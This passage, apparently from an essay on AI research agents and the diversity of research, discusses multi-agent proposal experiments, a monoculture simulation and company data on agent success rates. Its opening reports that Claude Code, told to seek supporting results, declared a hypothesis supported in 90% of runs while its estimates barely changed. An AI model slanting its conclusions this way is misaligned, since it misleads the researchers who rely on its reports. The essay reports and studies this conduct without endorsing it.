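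When Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to act as a researcher opposed to immigration, the agents changed their methods but reached about the same estimates and verdicts. When they told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, its estimates barely changed, but it declared the hypothesis supported in 90% of runs, up from 10%. The equivalent in benchmark research might be an instruction to report an improvement, which could lead many labs to announce the same conclusion after running quite different experiments.

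These agents had no score to raise, which is the most important difference from an automated research loop. Their variety suggests that language models don't have to produce uniform work, and that the narrowing in the loops was due in large part to repeated feedback. But the tasks were so different that this comparison is only suggestive. Alizadeh and colleagues also chose the question for the agents, so their experiment can't show whether agents would choose the same questions.

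### Groups of agents that write proposals

The choice of question matters more in an experiment from April 2026. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents discuss a topic and then write a research proposal. Each kind of group held 50 separate sessions on each of 20 topics, which produced more than 10,000 proposals.

Their main measure of variety was the Vendi score, roughly the number of distinct ideas in a collection:

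$$V = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Big)$$

To calculate the Vendi score, one makes a table of how similar each of the $n$ proposals is to every other, from 0 to 1, and divides every entry by $n$. The $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of this table. The score is 1 if all the proposals are identical, because one eigenvalue is 1 and the rest are 0, and $n$ if they have nothing in common. Two proposals with a similarity of 0.5 give eigenvalues of 0.75 and 0.25 and a score of about 1.75. Five experts who compared pairs of collections agreed with the Vendi score about which was more varied 87% of the time.

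Groups of agents playing junior researchers, with nobody in charge, scored 8.08 for variety. Groups playing experts from different fields scored 4.65, the lowest of the five kinds of group. The experts' proposals got higher marks for overall quality (8.50 out of 10, compared with 7.88), but the juniors' proposals seemed more workable. Seniority alone did not cause the loss of variety, because in a separate test with no hierarchy, agents playing senior researchers produced more variety than those playing juniors.

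Adding agents to a group increased its diversity very little. Going from three agents to seven raised the total Vendi score only from about 3.1 to 3.3, and the score per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47. Chen, Tong and colleagues also found that groups converged too early when every agent could communicate with many others.

The sessions had no contact, so a low score means that separate groups made similar proposals. This similarity is a loss of the second kind of variety in the entropy formula, and it is the best experimental evidence that copies of one model, organized in the same way, will repeat one another's ideas. Chen, Tong and colleagues blame the organization more than the model, because changing who was in charge made a large difference.

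However, the "experts" were the same kind of language model with different instructions, and nobody carried out the proposals. There were also no human groups for comparison, and fifty committees of professors might produce rather similar grant applications too.

### A simulated community with a shared adviser

To see how similar advice would affect a community over time, *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* simulates 100 researchers. Each has a strategy made up of 20 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to make a certain assumption. The value of a strategy $d$ is

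$$f(d) = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{i=1}^{20}\phi_i(d_i; S_i)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the payoff from decision $i$. It depends on the choice $d_i$ and on the choices for the five or nine other decisions in $S_i$. Because the decisions interact, a researcher can reach a strategy that no single change would improve, even though a much better one exists. Such a strategy resembles a dead end in the maze experiments.

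In every round, a researcher copies a more successful colleague, asks an AI system for advice or tries changing one decision within their own expertise. The researcher keeps the change only if it raises the value. The AI system can advise on ten of the 20 decisions. In the simplest version, it advises everyone to make the same ten choices as the researcher currently doing best. A leaderboard with published code does something similar, so the results may apply to benchmark chasing even without AI.

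Uniform advice reduced variety by 25% on average, but whether this did any harm depended on how closely the AI's ten decisions were tied to the other ten. When a decision has nine links, its payoff depends on that decision and nine others. If at least eight of those ten were in the same half, low or moderate use of the AI improved the community's final results. If seven or fewer were, low or moderate use made little difference at best, and heavy use made the results worse.

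The AI's advice also helped weak communities more than strong ones. Researchers who could change only five decisions by themselves kept a small benefit to the end. Those who could change 15 started faster with the advice but often ended up worse off, because they stopped exploring too soon.

AI research probably resembles the harmful cases more than the helpful ones. It has many capable researchers, and the field's choices often depend on one another, as when capsule networks fit poorly with existing chips and software. This comparison is a judgment, because nobody has measured how closely the field's decisions are linked.

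The simulation also tested two remedies. Recommending the choices of a random researcher from the top tenth helped only where uniform advice already worked. Advice tailored to each researcher's strategy helped much more widely. At low rates of use, it also kept the community as varied as one without AI, or slightly more so. It worked even better when researchers focused their own exploration on decisions the AI couldn't advise on. But this version of the AI had exact information about what each possible change would achieve, which no real system has. A version that sometimes made mistakes did slightly worse.

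The simulation is also limited by its assumptions that researchers learn the true value of a change at once, that everyone has equal access to the AI, and that nobody gains from being first. Nearly every simulated community, with or without AI, ends up with a single strategy within 100 rounds. The simulation therefore measures how long variety lasts, rather than the permanent loss of variety that worries critics of benchmark chasing.

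### What agents do inside AI companies

Company records can show whether AI agents are taking over some kinds of research before others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, examines how well the company's coding agents do the work its researchers give them. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents succeeded without help 23% of the time in March and 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they handed over, so the rise in success rates may overstate how much the agents improved.

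Success also varied by type of work. Between August and mid-October, the success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. These figures don't support the idea that agents take over easily scored work first. Code for running models is among the easiest work in AI research to score, because an automatic test can check its answers and time it, while watching a training run for signs of trouble seems to need more judgment. Agents may have had less success with the code because it was harder to write.

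OpenAI's earlier post, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), supports the idea better. It sorts the agents' output into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and technical help and monitoring had grown notably by August. High-level planning remained a minimal share throughout. This measure understates planning, since a one-page plan can determine a month of coding. However, OpenAI also writes that people still set its priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

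The September post counted an attempt as a success or failure only when a program could determine the outcome. The success rates therefore exclude work whose outcome is hard to judge, and they would be the same whether agents did that work well or badly.

The division between human ideas and machine labor may not last. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that researchers interviewed for the November report complained about the agents' research judgment. They said people came up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but that OpenAI's agent Codex had helped generate key pretraining insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

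Anthropic's records have a similar gap. METR, a research organization, studied the company for 11 weeks for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other labs. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate also covers only clearly defined tasks, where one would expect to see progress first if agents favored work with a score, so it can't show whether other research sped up as much.

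These figures don't show whether the companies' research became narrower. To find out, a company would have to record who proposed each project, which method family it belonged to, whether it was scored automatically, and what the researchers dropped to make room for it.

### How agents could amplify the narrowing

Agents could strengthen the narrowing in three main ways and weaken it in three others. Each has some support, but nobody has observed any of them changing the variety of AI research as a whole.

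| Route | Evidence so far | Still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Shared models | Separate groups of agents wrote similar proposals | Labs will choose similar projects because they use the same models |
| Faster optimization | Ideas often became less varied during single runs | Separate runs will settle on the same ideas |
| Effort moving to scorable work | A formal model predicts it | Researchers will abandon work that is hard to score |
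| Cheap trials of unpopular ideas | Researchers at OpenAI are running more experiments | They will use the extra experiments on unpopular ideas |
| Cheap new benchmarks | A growing share of papers presents a benchmark or dataset | Agents will make benchmarks that other people use |
| Instructions to diversify | Changes to single loops made ideas more varied | Enough operators will want this, and their agents will spread out |

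Very few labs will want to do without agents. In OpenAI's survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have traded 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. Shared models are therefore a risk, because if most labs rent agents from two or three companies, they may all get the same suggestions. Alizadeh and colleagues' results give reason to doubt this, because 20 copies of one agent could still produce varied analyses.

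Researchers could test the first two routes together by running 100 loops on the same task, some with one language model and some with several, and showing the score to only half of them. Pooling the attempts would show whether sharing a model or seeing the score made separate runs more alike.

Autoresearch can run 300 rounds in little more than a day, so a group of agents could settle on one method before anyone has published a competing one. But fast agents would also saturate a benchmark sooner, and researchers tend to replace saturated benchmarks. A field might then spend less time stuck on each benchmark, or it might narrow in the same way on the next one.

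The argument about effort holds even if agents are original. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project with an automatic score and one without each take a researcher ten weeks. Agents then take over 80% of the work on the first and 20% of the work on the second, so the researcher needs two weeks for the first and eight for the second. Choosing the unscored project used to mean giving up one scored project, and now it means giving up four. If employers count papers, the pressure to choose scored work becomes much stronger, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of bonuses would predict.

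OpenAI expects the reverse within its own research, predicting that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of people's time. Both predictions can be right. A project needs both planning and code, so when agents write the code faster, people spend more of their time planning. But a researcher choosing between two complete projects can drop the slower one. People would then spend more of their time on unscored work within scored projects, while starting fewer projects that have no score.

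Managers can also override such pressures. Progress in safety is hard to score, yet EconoTimes reports that contributions to safety and alignment at OpenAI grew by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase among the research areas the company tracked. OpenAI attributes the increase to new hires, staff transfers and the aftermath of a security incident in July, so the growth was largely deliberate.

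### How agents could broaden research

Easy-to-run experiments are the most attractive way to counter narrowing, because they let a researcher try a strange idea without giving up a safe one. OpenAI ran a record number of experiments per active researcher in August 2026, though its computing power had also grown.

The saving may not reach the people who most need it. In October, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. Few doctoral students have such a budget. Cheap trials also make popular ideas cheaper to refine, so they won't shift the balance towards unpopular ideas unless somebody deliberately reserves some trials for them.

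The resources needed to run an experiment are not always the main obstacle to an unusual idea. In *AI won't fix a broken system*, Requarth repeats a comparison of AI in science to adding lanes to a highway when a tollbooth is causing the delay. If an idea fails mainly because reviewers want a record score, running a thousand more experiments will directly help only if one of them sets a record. The extra experiments could still help indirectly by letting the idea's inventor tune it enough for a fair comparison with existing methods.

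New benchmarks could protect variety in research by rewarding abilities that the old ones ignore. An AI agent might write the questions and scoring code for a neglected problem in an afternoon. But researchers already neglect many benchmarks. Good tests may also be getting harder to build, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. Agents would have to make benchmarks that people trust, and there is little evidence so far that they can.

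Instructions to diversify have the strongest experimental support of the three, since similar remedies made both He and colleagues' loops and Chen, Tong and colleagues' groups more varied. They are less certain to work across a field. If every lab tells its agents to avoid the learning rate, and the agents all have the same second choice, each lab's runs will improve while the field moves from one crowded method to another. To prevent this, the labs would need to give their agents different starting points, but a lab competing for the top of a leaderboard has little reason to accept a less promising one for the sake of everyone else.
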